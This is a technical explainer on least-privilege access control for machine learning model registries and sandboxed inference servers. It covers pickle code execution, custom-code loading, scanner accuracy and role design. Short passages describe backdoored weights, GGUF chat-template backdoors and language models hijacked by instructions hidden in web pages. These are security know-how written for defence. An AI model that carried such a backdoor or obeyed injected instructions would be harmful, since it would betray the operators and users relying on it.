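# Least-Privilege Access Control for Machine Learning Model Registries and Sandboxed Inference

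## Model registries, inference servers and the principle of least privilege

A model registry is a service that stores versions of trained machine learning models and information about them, and records which version is in use. Organisations that build machine learning into their products often retrain and replace models, so people and programs look up the current one in the registry. An inference server is a program that loads a model and uses it to answer requests. Between training and the inference server, a model file passes through several machines and accounts, and most of the accounts belong to programs.

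Access control for model registries and inference servers starts from the principle of least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. The rule matters because an attacker may have compromised a model by hiding code in its file, planting a backdoor in its weights, or hijacking the running instance. A compromised model can use any access the systems around it provide. Narrow registry permissions make tampering harder, and isolating the inference process limits what a tampered model can do once loaded.

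### The two parts of a registry

Most registries look like a single service, but a server sits in front of two separate stores. A database holds names, version numbers, training parameters and similar metadata. An artifact store, which is file or object storage such as Amazon S3, holds the model files. According to the *Architecture Overview* for MLflow, a popular open-source registry, cheap storage suits the files better because they are too large for the database and people fetch them less often than metadata.

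Registries differ in how closely they tie an entry to its model file. Kubeflow's *Architecture* describes that open-source project's registry as "a passive repository for metadata", and each entry points to a file stored elsewhere. In the workspace registry of Databricks, a commercial data platform, registering a model copies the file into storage that the registry manages. Where the entry is only a pointer, anyone who can write to the storage location can replace the file without changing the entry, and nobody will notice unless a program compares the file with a recorded fingerprint.

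Each part also has its own permissions. For the hosted version of MLflow on Amazon Web Services (AWS), *Set up IAM permissions for MLflow* lists one set of permissions for calling MLflow's interface and another for reaching S3 storage and Amazon's own model registry. In a self-run installation, the administrator has to choose how users reach stored files. MLflow can act as a proxy, fetching files for users with the server's own storage credentials. Users then need no storage credentials, but everyone with access to the server shares its access to every artifact it can reach. Alternatively, the server can give out only the file's address, and each user or program fetches the file directly with its own credentials. According to MLflow, this may be poor practice for security governance, though it spares the server a lot of traffic. Neither arrangement is narrower in every respect, because direct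 access puts storage credentials in more hands but lets the storage system distinguish between users.

### From training job to first answer

A small classifier is enough to show the whole path. It receives a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit and returns the digit.

When a data scientist starts the training job, it runs under a machine identity, an account for programs rather than people, instead of her own account. On SageMaker, AWS's machine learning service, this identity is an execution role, a set of permissions that the service assumes while working for the customer. She needs a separate permission to pass the role to the service. The job uses the role to list and read the training images, write the finished model to storage, fetch its software and write logs, according to AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*.

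Next, the data scientist or an automated pipeline registers the model by creating an entry for it, which requires permission to write to the registry's metadata. MLflow numbers the models registered under a given name sequentially, starting with version 1. By default, the server does not check the file address given in a new entry. An administrator can set a pattern of approved locations so that the server rejects entries that point anywhere else.

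Promotion means marking a version as the one that production systems will load. MLflow does this with a movable label called an alias. A team attaches the alias "champion" to version 1, for example, and production programs load whichever version carries it. SageMaker uses an approval status. A person can change the status by hand, or a pipeline can do it when the model passes an evaluation, and the caller must first assume an execution role with the relevant permissions, according to AWS's *Update a model package stage and status example (boto3)*. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that, in projects built on Amazon's templates, changing a version's status to "Approved" starts the automated deployment pipeline. Changing an approved version to "Rejected" also starts the pipeline, which then deploys the latest version that is still approved.

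Promotion requires write access to only a single field, the smallest write on the path, yet anyone with that access can choose which model customers get. Permissions on the artifact store do not restrict this choice, because promotion does not access the model files.

On KServe, open-source software for serving models, a separate loader fetches the model before the inference server starts. *Model Registry Custom Storage Initializer* documents one such loader, which extracts the model's name and version from the deployment request, queries the registry for the file's location, and downloads the file. It needs to read only one registry entry and one file. The loader runs under a service account, a machine identity in Kubernetes, the system that runs KServe's programs across a cluster of machines. KServe's *Deploy InferenceService with a saved model on S3* shows how the software passes that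 account's storage credentials to the loader. However, Kubernetes assigns a service account to a whole pod, a group of programs that it deploys together, so the inference server runs under the loader's account even after the download is finished.

In KServe's example, the client's first request is a 28 by 28 grid of ones. The server returns ten scores and the answer 5, because the classifier must pick a digit even when the grid shows none. To answer, the server needs the weights in memory, the request and a way to send the reply. It does not need the training images, the registry or the artifact store. Some models do need more, such as a customer record from a database. For those cases, AWS instructs users to add the permission to the execution role, which also lets any code inside the container read the same records.

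### Least privilege as an aim, roles as a means

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the principle its standard form in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, writing that all programs and users should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* describes it as one of the paper's eight design principles. The original passage, reprinted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, gives two reasons for it. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, and it reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, so fewer improper interactions occur. The first reason holds whatever the source of the fault, so the principle also applies easily to a model that someone has tampered with.

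The digit classifier shows what least privilege requires in practice. According to AWS's troubleshooting advice, creating a deployable model on SageMaker takes only permission to read from storage, whereas a training job must read, write and list. An organisation that reuses the training role for serving therefore unnecessarily lets the inference server overwrite files. The organisation must also choose which files the role can read. AWS publishes one serving policy that lets the role read any stored object and another that limits it to the model file, and the classifier works equally well under both.

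Role-based access control (RBAC) is a method for arranging permissions: administrators grant permissions to named roles and assign people or programs to those roles. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, defined it exactly. Their core model begins with a set of users, a set of roles, a set of operations such as "read" or "write", and a set of objects such as files. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on one or more objects. Two relations connect these sets:

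- User assignment, UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, records which users hold which roles.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ PERMISSIONS × ROLES, records which permissions belong to which roles.

Both relations are many-to-many, so a user can hold several roles and a role can have several users. The model also includes sessions. In a session a user activates some of the roles assigned to them, and the permissions available are the union of the permissions of the active roles:

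available(s) = ⋃ assigned_permissions(r), over all roles r active in session s.

Suppose the data scientist holds the roles "trainer" and "promoter", and only "promoter" includes permission to move the "champion" label. If she opens a session with "trainer" alone, a malicious package in her notebook cannot use that session to change which model production loads. Ferraiolo and colleagues restricted "user" to human beings for simplicity, but noted that the concept extends to machines and autonomous agents. A model registry needs that extension because programs do most of the reading and much of the writing. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where several of them worked, their role-based access control model became an American national standard in 2004 and was revised in 2012.

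Least privilege is a goal and RBAC is one way to achieve it, though people often treat them as the same thing. The definition above doesn't limit how many permissions a role may hold, so a company that puts every permission into one role and assigns everybody to it is still practising RBAC, but ignoring least privilege. Ready-made roles can also be too broad. A single policy that AWS supplies for SageMaker jobs covers access to stored data, publishing model packages, invoking functions and managing network interfaces, and few jobs will need all of it. Least privilege is also older than RBAC, whose first formal model dates from 1992 by NIST's account. An administrator can apply it without roles, for example by listing on each file the accounts that may read it, but it is easier to keep a dozen roles narrow than several hundred individual accounts.

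### What a running server holds and what it can reach

A program usually proves which identity it is acting under by sending a token, a string of characters, with each request. Most tokens work for whoever holds them, so a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use one. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* describes short-lived tokens that are replaced automatically, and advises against the older kind that never expire. Kubernetes also places a token in every pod, whether or not the program needs one, unless an administrator turns this off. MLflow can issue download links that work in a similar way. According to MLflow's *Artifact Stores*, anyone with such a link can fetch the file until the link expires, by default after 300 seconds.

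On a rented cloud machine, programs commonly get their tokens from the metadata service, a local address that supplies credentials for the machine's own account, so nobody has to copy secret keys onto the machine. (This service is unrelated to the metadata in a model registry.) But according to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, applications on a machine can authenticate as the account attached to it and reach every resource that the account can. Unless an administrator blocks the address, any code that arrived inside a model file can get the same access.

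Inference servers usually run in containers. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the system, including its own files and network settings. It still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a kernel flaw can let code in one container break out and reach the others.

A sandbox is any environment that restricts what the code inside it can reach. An ordinary container is a weak sandbox, and engineers strengthen it by removing network routes, credentials and access to the kernel. The problem is old. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines "confinement" as letting a borrowed program work on data while making sure that it cannot release the information. A company that downloads a model from a stranger and runs it on customer records wants confinement.

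The blast radius of a component is everything an attacker can read, change or run after taking it over. It is often larger than the permissions on the component's own account, because one stolen credential may give access to another. An administrator who has the full set of permission assignments can work out everything the attacker could reach this way. If the digit classifier's account can read only one file, an attacker who takes over the classifier gains little beyond that file and the requests that pass through the server. If the account can also write to the artifact store, the attacker can replace other models, and the blast radius includes every server that will load one of them.

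Anyone who runs such a system therefore needs to know what each identity may do to the registry and what a model can reach once a server has loaded it.

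## What it means for a model to be compromised

The three ways of compromising a model each give the attacker a different kind of access.

A malicious model file contains code that runs when a program loads the file, with all the permissions of that program's account. On the digit classifier's server, the code could read other files, open network connections and request credentials from the metadata service. It can do this before the server answers its first request, and the classifier may still recognise digits correctly afterwards.

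A backdoored model is one whose weights someone has altered so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. The model runs no hostile code, and the attacker controls some of its answers but has no direct access to the machine. A backdoored digit classifier might read a 1 with a small mark in the corner as a 7, which would matter if a bank used it to read cheques.

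A hijacked model starts out sound, but an attacker takes control of it through hostile input while it runs. The input might be instructions hidden in a web page that a user asks a language model to summarise. The attacker can then use whatever tools and data the operator has given the model, often only until the session ends. An attacker would gain almost nothing by hijacking the digit classifier, because it can only return a digit.

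Backdoored and hijacked models do harm through access that somebody granted on purpose. A hostile file can also use access that the operator never meant the model to have. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. They looked for files that attack the host machine and excluded poisoning, which corrupts a model's predictions. The other scans described below also look for hostile files, so their counts don't measure how many models have backdoors.

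### How a pickle file runs code

Most machine learning engineers work in Python, whose built-in pickle format can save almost any object to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Python carries them out in order, adding and removing values at the top of a pile called a stack. When it reaches the stop instruction, it returns the top value as the loaded model. Most instructions create ordinary data such as numbers and lists. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the security risk to instructions that import a function or class from a Python library, call it, or alter an existing object.

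These instructions have a legitimate use. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of a model whose weights sit in a separate file. The programmer registers a function that reads that file, and pickle stores a reference to the function along with its arguments. When Python loads the model, it calls the function and puts the result in the model. But pickle does not check which function the pickle file refers to, so an attacker can choose one that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it. Pickle's designers intended it to work like this, so no patch will fix it, and Python's documentation warns against loading untrusted files.

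Pickle seems to be becoming less common among new models. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, and found that about 45% contained pickle files. Qin and colleagues examined similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 929 of 10,023 (9.3%). The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one includes old repositories that people still download. A company that has been adding models to its registry for years may well have many pickle files. Even among the new repositories, one pickle file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

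### Custom code that users agree to trust

Even a model whose weights are plain numbers needs code that specifies how to combine them. For a standard design, a library such as Hugging Face's transformers already contains this code. A team that invents a new design often puts its own Python files in the repository beside the weights. To load such a model, the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. The library then downloads the files and runs them with the same permissions as any other program the user starts.

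In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is on five hosting platforms. They counted about 45,000 repositories. This total includes every repository on the two smallest platforms, but on the other three it includes only those that had a custom-code tag or contained files with names that loading software looks for.

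| Platform | Repositories | With custom code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.6% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

Custom-code repositories make up a small share of those on the large platforms, but new model releases add to their number quickly. On Hugging Face, the monthly count of new custom-code repositories peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba both released new families of language models.

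Siddiq and colleagues then found that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files could run during loading, and searched those with automatic code checkers. The checkers flagged many repositories, but mostly for minor faults. On Hugging Face, one checker flagged 7.7% of the repositories, and 78% of its findings were the same low-severity warning about a common debugging statement. A search for malware signatures matched 7% of repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a 3D graphics format. The study therefore shows how many repositories can run code on loading, but not how many are hostile. It covers only public platforms, and the researchers caution that private registries may differ.

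As of October 2025, none of the five platforms fully sandboxed custom code during loading. Only Hugging Face had documented automatic scanning of uploads, while OpenMMLab relied on its maintainers to review contributions. Users therefore mostly have to decide for themselves whether to run custom code, and they often misunderstand the decision. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 developer discussions and found that many people thought the option to allow custom code only let the library read metadata.

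### What weights-only formats remove and what they leave

A weights-only format stores a model's numbers without any code. The best known is safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a safetensors file as a header in JSON, a plain text format for structured data, followed by the raw numbers. The header records the position of each tensor, or block of numbers, so a program can load one block without reading the rest. The file cannot make the loader call a function, which removes the danger that pickle creates. Kellas and colleagues report that safetensors has passed independent security audits.

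PyTorch, one of the most popular machine learning libraries, still reads pickle files, but its weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, blocks any function outside a short approved list. This also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that the mode would reject. Some developers respond by switching the protection off, and the text-processing library flair does so to load its own models.

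Neither approach covers everything that comes with a model. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out that weights-only sharing shifts the problem of trust to the code that defines the model, which users must still get from somewhere. The risk is small if the code comes from a well-known library, but if it comes from the same stranger as the weights, the user has to turn on `trust_remote_code` again and the safe format adds little protection.

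The weights can also contain a backdoor, which checking the file's structure would not reveal. Some formats store other material that affects the model's behaviour. GGUF, a popular format for language models, stores a chat template alongside the weights, which inference software uses to arrange the user's messages before the model processes them. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), the software loads the template automatically, and anyone who can edit the file can change the template with standard tools. An attacker with write access to the artifact store could therefore plant a backdoor without retraining the model.

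### How well scanners find hostile files

A static scanner examines a model file without loading it. Most of these scanners compare the functions in a pickle file with a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. Hugging Face runs one of them, PickleScan, on uploaded files.

Lists work poorly when a function has both harmless and hostile uses. Many image-recognition models, for example, use a basic Python function that fetches a named part of an object, and attackers can use it too. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless models it scanned, or about 25%. Another scanner, Fickling, flagged almost all of them. The sample was difficult because it consisted of files that Hugging Face had either failed to scan or already labelled unsafe.

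Scanners also miss hostile files. Machine learning libraries can open many kinds of archive, and a scanner that does not open an archive the way the library does never examines the code inside. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on seven files that exploited this mismatch, and none of the scanners could scan any of them.

The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, lets the real library open the file, then imitates the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones. It records how the model would use each suspicious function and asks a language model whether that use looks legitimate. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught all the malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers assembled the test set partly from cases that had exposed weaknesses in other scanners, so DITTO's advantage over them may be smaller on ordinary files.

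Run-time detection means running the model and watching what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a system that loads each model in a separate process, feeds it made-up input, and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, start a process or use the network. ModelShield links each call to the model operation that caused it and compares the sequence with 195 attack patterns. It raises an alarm if a model reads a sensitive file and then sends a similar amount of data to another machine, but not if the model only reads the file.

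Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. ModelShield detected 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models scanned there. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One gave the attacker a remote command line on the victim's machine. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the platform's scanners detected it. The other collected information about the machine and sent it out over the network. Nineteen of the 41 models acted only when a program used them after loading, so a check that stopped after loading would have missed them.

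Ali and Case also compared ModelShield with four static scanners on these uploads and on a test collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled.

| Tool | Caught, of 84 malicious test files | Wrongly flagged, of 252 harmless test files | Caught, of 41 malicious uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
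| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

ModelShield necessarily gets a perfect score in the last column, because the 41 uploads are the ones it detected. The test files show more about what it misses. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything that Ali and Case count as malicious, and most of those just printed a message. Four had faults or missing parts that stopped them from working, and one was harmless but mislabeled. The other nine are more worrying because they could have worked on another machine. They failed only because the test machine lacked some software or ran Linux instead of Windows.

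To check whether ModelShield had missed malicious models among real uploads, Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together the scanners flagged 565, of which 8 were malicious, so a reviewer would have to examine about 70 flagged models to find each malicious one. ModelShield had caught 5 of the 8. The full scan therefore probably included more than 41 malicious models, though eight cases are too few to show how many more. Ali and Case continued to scan Hugging Face until 19 August 2026 and detected 105 more malicious models among 224,164.

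Digregorio and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate with a different detector. They recorded how each machine learning library normally interacts with the operating system, then flagged any model that behaved differently. The detector flagged 23 of 77,974 files from Hugging Face, about one in 3,400, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. This count may also be low, because the researchers monitored files only during loading and excluded the 12% that needed extra software.

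Both run-time systems can miss code that runs only for a particular input, date or environment. They are also slower than most static scanners. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 seconds for ModelScan and less than 0.1 seconds for PickleScan.

### Do safe formats and scanning make isolation unnecessary?

If an organisation can keep hostile files out, it may seem pointless to isolate the inference process as well. The argument needs four premises:

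1. A model can attack the machine only by running code that came with it.
2. A file in a safe format contains no code.
3. If a model does need its own code, a scanner will detect anything hostile before a server loads it.
4. The loading software obeys the restrictions that its operator has set.

If all four are true, hostile code never reaches the inference server, and isolation adds cost without adding protection.

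Premise 1 does not account for hijacking. A hijacked language model with access to tools can do damage using software that the operator installed for good reasons, even if the model's file was clean. The premise also does not account for bugs in the parser, the part of the program that reads the file. A malformed file could exploit a memory error there without containing any Python code. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports a fairly reassuring test in which an automatic tool ran a GGUF parser on altered files more than 12 million times in 24 hours without causing a crash. Such a test covers only a fraction of the possible inputs, so it does not prove that the parser is secure.

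Premise 2 holds for safetensors but not for every format with a reputation for safety. Digregorio and colleagues (2025) examined Keras, a deep learning library, and Skops, a tool for saving scikit-learn models. Both describe the model in JSON, and both were advertised as having secure ways to load it. The researchers found six flaws, each of which allowed a crafted file to run any code the attacker chose. For example, Keras did not check that something listed as a layer of the model was actually a layer. Skops checked a function's full name but ignored part of the name when it called the function, so a different function could run.

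The developers fixed all six flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that it does not treat Keras's "safe mode" as a security boundary. Users may trust such labels too much. In the researchers' survey of 53 people who had loaded or shared models, 44 worried about hostile code when safe mode was off, but only 8 did when it was on. The flaws came from rebuilding a whole model from a description. The study did not test safetensors, which does not attempt this.

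PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, missed 18 of the 41 malicious uploads, which is hard to reconcile with premise 3. A scanner can also give a misleadingly clean result for a format it does not support. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited the flaws they had found. None of the platform's scanners supported the Skops format, and Hugging Face labelled two of the malicious files "Safe". Custom code is another gap. Siddiq and colleagues ran four common scanners on their repositories and found nothing in the Python code that could run on loading. That code may have been clean, but these scanners mainly examine model files and were not built to check it.

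Premise 4 has failed more than once in vLLM, a popular inference server. In January 2026, OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software, recorded that vLLM ran code from model repositories during start-up even when the operator had turned `trust_remote_code` off. The developers fixed this, but two files for particular models still had the option permanently turned on, so vLLM could run custom code even when the operator had refused it. According to OSV, this second flaw survived two earlier fixes because it was in a different part of the program. It affected versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0, according to NVD, the US government's database of software flaws.

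One could accept all this and still argue that the remaining risk is too small to justify the expense of isolation. Malicious uploads are rare. If a company picked 50 models at random from those that Ali and Case scanned on Hugging Face, it would have about a 2% chance of getting at least one of the 41 malicious ones, and about a 0.1% chance of getting one of the two real-world malware samples. Most companies choose models from well-known publishers, so their risk is probably even lower.

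Scanning also takes little compute, because a company needs to scan each model version only once. A single copy of ModelShield can process nearly 5,000 models a day. But isolation has to work for as long as the server runs, and it can interfere with developers' work. In the discussions that Siddiq and colleagues read, developers complained that sandboxing and other restrictions on managed hosting services prevented them from deploying models with custom code.

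The case for relying on scanning alone is strongest for a company that loads only safetensors files from established publishers, uses model designs already built into its library, and gives its models no tools, because it is unlikely to encounter a hostile file. But scanning only makes an attack less likely to get through. It does not limit the damage if one does. Even when the chance of an attack is small, losing one file and some requests is easier to accept than losing every model in the artifact store.

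The low rates also come from counting uploads on public platforms, where most uploaders have no particular victim in mind, so the rates are a poor guide to the risk of a targeted attack. An attacker who takes over a trusted publisher's account can reach companies that would never download a model from a stranger. An attacker who can write to a company's own registry does not need a public platform, and the likelihood of such an attack depends on who has permission to write to the registry.

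## Roles and permissions on a model registry

Write access to a registry can mean adding a new version, replacing the file behind an old one, or changing which version production loads. Many registries grant all three permissions together, although a training job only needs to add versions. The other two are much more useful to an attacker who steals the job's account.

### What an attacker gains from each action

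Listing models and downloading them are both forms of read access. A list gives an attacker names, version histories, training parameters and often file addresses, which is enough to pick a target. Downloading gives the attacker the weights. If a company sells access to the model, the attacker has stolen its product and can also test hostile inputs on a private copy without leaving a trace in the company's logs.

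Adding a version puts a new file beside the existing ones. Production servers continue to load the promoted version, so the new file does nothing until somebody opens or promotes it. The exception is a server that always loads the newest version. MLflow has an alias called "latest" that points to the highest version number, according to a bug fix listed in Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes*, so uploading a version also promotes it on any server that loads "latest".

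An attacker who can overwrite an existing version can replace a file that people have already approved and so avoid review. No role needs permission to overwrite, because anyone with a corrected file can add it as a new version.

An attacker who can only promote model versions is limited to the files already in the registry. They could bring back an old version with a known weakness or release a half-finished experiment. If they can also upload, they can put any file into production.

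Deleting a version can stop a service the next time its server restarts, and it destroys the evidence of what the server was running. If the deployment system responds by loading an older version, the deletion in effect promotes that version. The ability to change permissions is the most useful to an attacker, who can use it to gain every other permission and to set up a second account that still works after the company closes the first.

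### Separating upload from promotion

Training jobs are among the most exposed processes that write to a registry because they run often, install third-party packages and read data from many sources. Promoting a model to production happens less often, and a program can do it without installing anything or opening the model file. If the same account handles both training and promotion, an attacker who compromises a training job can control which models reach production. With separate accounts, the attacker must also take over the promotion account or trick whoever approves new versions.

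Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over the training account in a given year and a 1% chance of taking over the promoting account. If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be 0.05%. They often aren't independent, because reviewing a model usually involves loading it, and a hostile file then runs with the reviewing account's permissions. If an automated pipeline evaluates models and also promotes the ones that pass, a hostile file can use the pipeline's permissions to promote itself.

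The evaluation job should therefore run under an account whose only registry permission is to read the new version. A second program, which never opens the model, can move the production label when the score is high enough. Hostile code could still report a false score, so the scoring should run in a separate process that receives only the model's answers. These measures don't catch a well-made backdoor, but they ensure that an attacker needs somebody else's approval to put a model into production.

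Some model registries let users request a change rather than make it themselves. In Databricks' older workspace registry, a user can request that a model version move to another stage. Databricks' *List transition requests* describes how a program retrieves the open requests and each requester's name. Similarly, the JavaScript package registry npm lets an automated build stage a package instead of publishing it directly.

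### A table of roles

The following roles would suit a company with several teams, each responsible for its own models. "Team" means all of one team's models.

| Role | List | Download | Add a version | Overwrite | Promote | Delete | Change permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Team | Team | Experimental models only | No | No | No | No |
| Training job | One model | Starting model, if any | One model | No | No | No | No |
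| Reviewer | Team | Team | No | No | Team | No | No |
| Inference server | One model | Promoted version of one model | No | No | No | No | No |
| Administrator | All | No | No | No | No | All | All |

No production server loads experimental models, so researchers can upload to them freely. A training job downloads a model only to fine-tune it. Reviewers cannot upload, so they cannot approve their own files. In a small company the same person may be both researcher and reviewer, but separating the roles is still useful as long as the training job runs under its own account.

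The limits in the administrator's row depend partly on trust, because anyone who can change permissions can give themselves the missing ones, and the software may not check administrators at all. NVIDIA's *Permissions Reference* for its NeMo platform describes a platform administrator who bypasses all permission checks. A company can require a second person to approve changes to permissions and keep the logs where the administrator cannot edit them. NeMo also has a JobRunner role for programs, separate from the roles meant for people.

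Some registries don't support these distinctions. According to Red Hat's *Managing model registry permissions*, everyone with access to a registry can register, edit, deploy and delete the models in it. A company using Red Hat's product would have to run multiple registries to separate its teams' access.

### What three registries can and cannot express

MLflow, the Hugging Face Hub and Unity Catalog divide the actions on a model registry differently. Unity Catalog is part of Databricks' cloud platform and is newer than the company's workspace registry.

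| Action | MLflow (3.17 and later) | Hugging Face Hub | Unity Catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read metadata | READ | read | EXECUTE |
| Download files | READ | read | EXECUTE |
| Add a version | EDIT | write | CREATE MODEL VERSION |
| Promote | EDIT | write | Ownership |
| Delete a model | MANAGE | write | Ownership |

MLflow's permission levels are cumulative, so EDIT includes READ, and MANAGE includes everything. Under the rules in MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, which predate version 3.17, adding a version and moving an alias both required the right to update the model, so any training job that could upload a version could also promote one. Whoever creates a model automatically receives MANAGE on it, so a training job that registers a new model can delete it and share it with others. An administrator can avoid this by creating the model's registry entry before the job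 first runs.

MLflow 3.17, released on 7 October 2026, let administrators grant rights over versions separately from rights over the model that contains them. MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* explains that the grant on versions determines which actions an account can take, while the grant on the model determines which model's versions it can act on. For example, an administrator could give the digit classifier's training job READ on the classifier and EDIT on versions, which would let the job add versions but not edit the model itself.

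MLflow does not accept a grant on the versions of one named model, so EDIT on versions applies to every model that the account can read. By default, every account can read every model on the server, so a role intended for one classifier would let the job add versions to all the company's models. To prevent this, the administrator has to change the default to no access or divide the server into workspaces, which are separate areas whose models and roles do not overlap.

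Even then, an MLflow job that reads eight models and adds versions to only one of them needs EDIT on that whole model. MLflow's documentation also does not specify whether moving an alias counts as editing the model or editing a version. Separating upload from promotion depends on the answer, so an administrator should test how MLflow handles this with a spare account before relying on it.

Since MLflow 3.17, administrators can also use DENY, which overrides other grants. For example, a role can allow reading every model but deny access to a confidential one. However, DENY has no effect on a workspace's managers. MLflow attaches grants to a model's name, so if somebody renames a model, grants on the new name could start to apply to it. The server now blocks a rename if a role has a grant on exactly the old or the new name.

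On the Hugging Face Hub, each model is a repository, and permissions apply to the repository as a whole. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* describes a "write" role that covers every repository an organisation owns. Companies on paid plans can narrow this with resource groups, which are sets of repositories with their own members. According to *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*, each repository can belong to only one group, but a person can belong to several. Within a group, members with the "write" role can still delete or rename any of its repositories. A "contributor" can change only the repositories they created, which suits researchers fairly well.

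Programs connect to the Hub with tokens. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* recommends a separate token for each use and only fine-grained tokens in production. A fine-grained token can be limited to reading one model. An organisation can require an administrator to approve such tokens before they can access its repositories, and on the Enterprise plan it can permanently revoke them.

These tokens belong to a person's account. Automated pipelines have had an alternative since June 2026. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced that a pipeline could prove its identity through the service that runs it and receive a short-lived token in exchange. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, explains that this method benefits package registries generally because nobody has to give a long-lived and possibly powerful token to an outside system.

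The Hub has no separate permission for promoting a model. Programs that load a model without naming a revision get the newest files on its main branch, so anyone who can write to that branch can change what they load. A company can work around this with two repositories. The training job writes to one, and only the reviewer can copy files into the other, which the production servers read.

Unity Catalog has the clearest separation between upload and promotion. According to Microsoft Azure, which offers Databricks as a service, an account needs EXECUTE to load a model, CREATE MODEL VERSION to add a version, and ownership of the model to set an alias. A training job can therefore be allowed to upload versions but not promote them. The reviewer's permissions can't be restricted in the same way, because the reviewer has to own the model, and Databricks lets an owner delete it along with all its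 versions. An attacker who takes over the reviewer's account therefore gains full control of the model.

Read access is also hard to subdivide in Unity Catalog. Databricks' *w.registered_models* lists EXECUTE as the permission for viewing a model's metadata, reading its files and sending it requests. A colleague who is given EXECUTE only to query the model can therefore also copy it. Companies can still keep production models in a separate catalog, and Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* suggests giving data scientists read-only access to them.

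On AWS, the access controls available to a company depend on which registry interface it uses. SageMaker's own registry has separate permissions for adding a version and changing its stage, according to AWS's *Set up IAM permissions for MLflow Apps*. But on the MLflow servers that AWS hosts, the permission to create a version applies to a whole server, according to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker with MLflow*, so teams that share a server cannot use it to stop each other from adding model versions.

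### Blast radius as a graph

A blast radius is easier to work out from a graph than from lists of permissions. The graph's nodes are accounts, model files, production labels and servers. An edge runs from x to y if whoever controls x can read y, change y, or obtain y's credentials.

Suppose an attacker takes over node s. Two sets then describe the damage:

- Control(s) contains s and every node that can be reached from it along "can change" and "can obtain the credentials of" edges.
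- Read(s) contains every node that some member of Control(s) can read.

The blast radius of s is Control(s) ∪ Read(s). A path ends at a "can read" edge, because reading a file does not let the attacker act as anyone else. If the file contains a password, the graph also needs a credentials edge. Each model file also has a "can change" edge to every server that loads it, since hostile code in the file could take over the server. This edge overstates the danger of a file that can carry a backdoor but not hostile code.

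Most of the edges come directly from the permission settings, and a standard graph search finds everything reachable from a given account. People tend to forget the edges for credentials. For example, some projects publish automatically from GitHub to PyPI, the main index of Python packages. Any workflow in such a project's repository can request an identity token if it has a certain permission, so PyPI advises treating the ability to run the publishing workflow like possession of a password. In the graph, everyone who can edit that workflow has an edge to the publishing account.

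Suppose a company has 40 models, eight for each of its five teams. Each model has its own server, which loads whichever version is labeled "champion" without checking the file. Each team has one account for its training jobs, and an attacker steals one of these accounts.

| What the stolen account can do | Models read | Models replaced in production |
|---|---|---|
| Read, upload and promote across the registry | 40 | 40 |
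| Read and upload for one team's models, without promotion | 8 | 0 |
| The same narrow registry role, plus read and write access to the whole artifact store | 40 | 40 |
| The same narrow registry role, but the team's evaluation job can promote | 8 | 8 |

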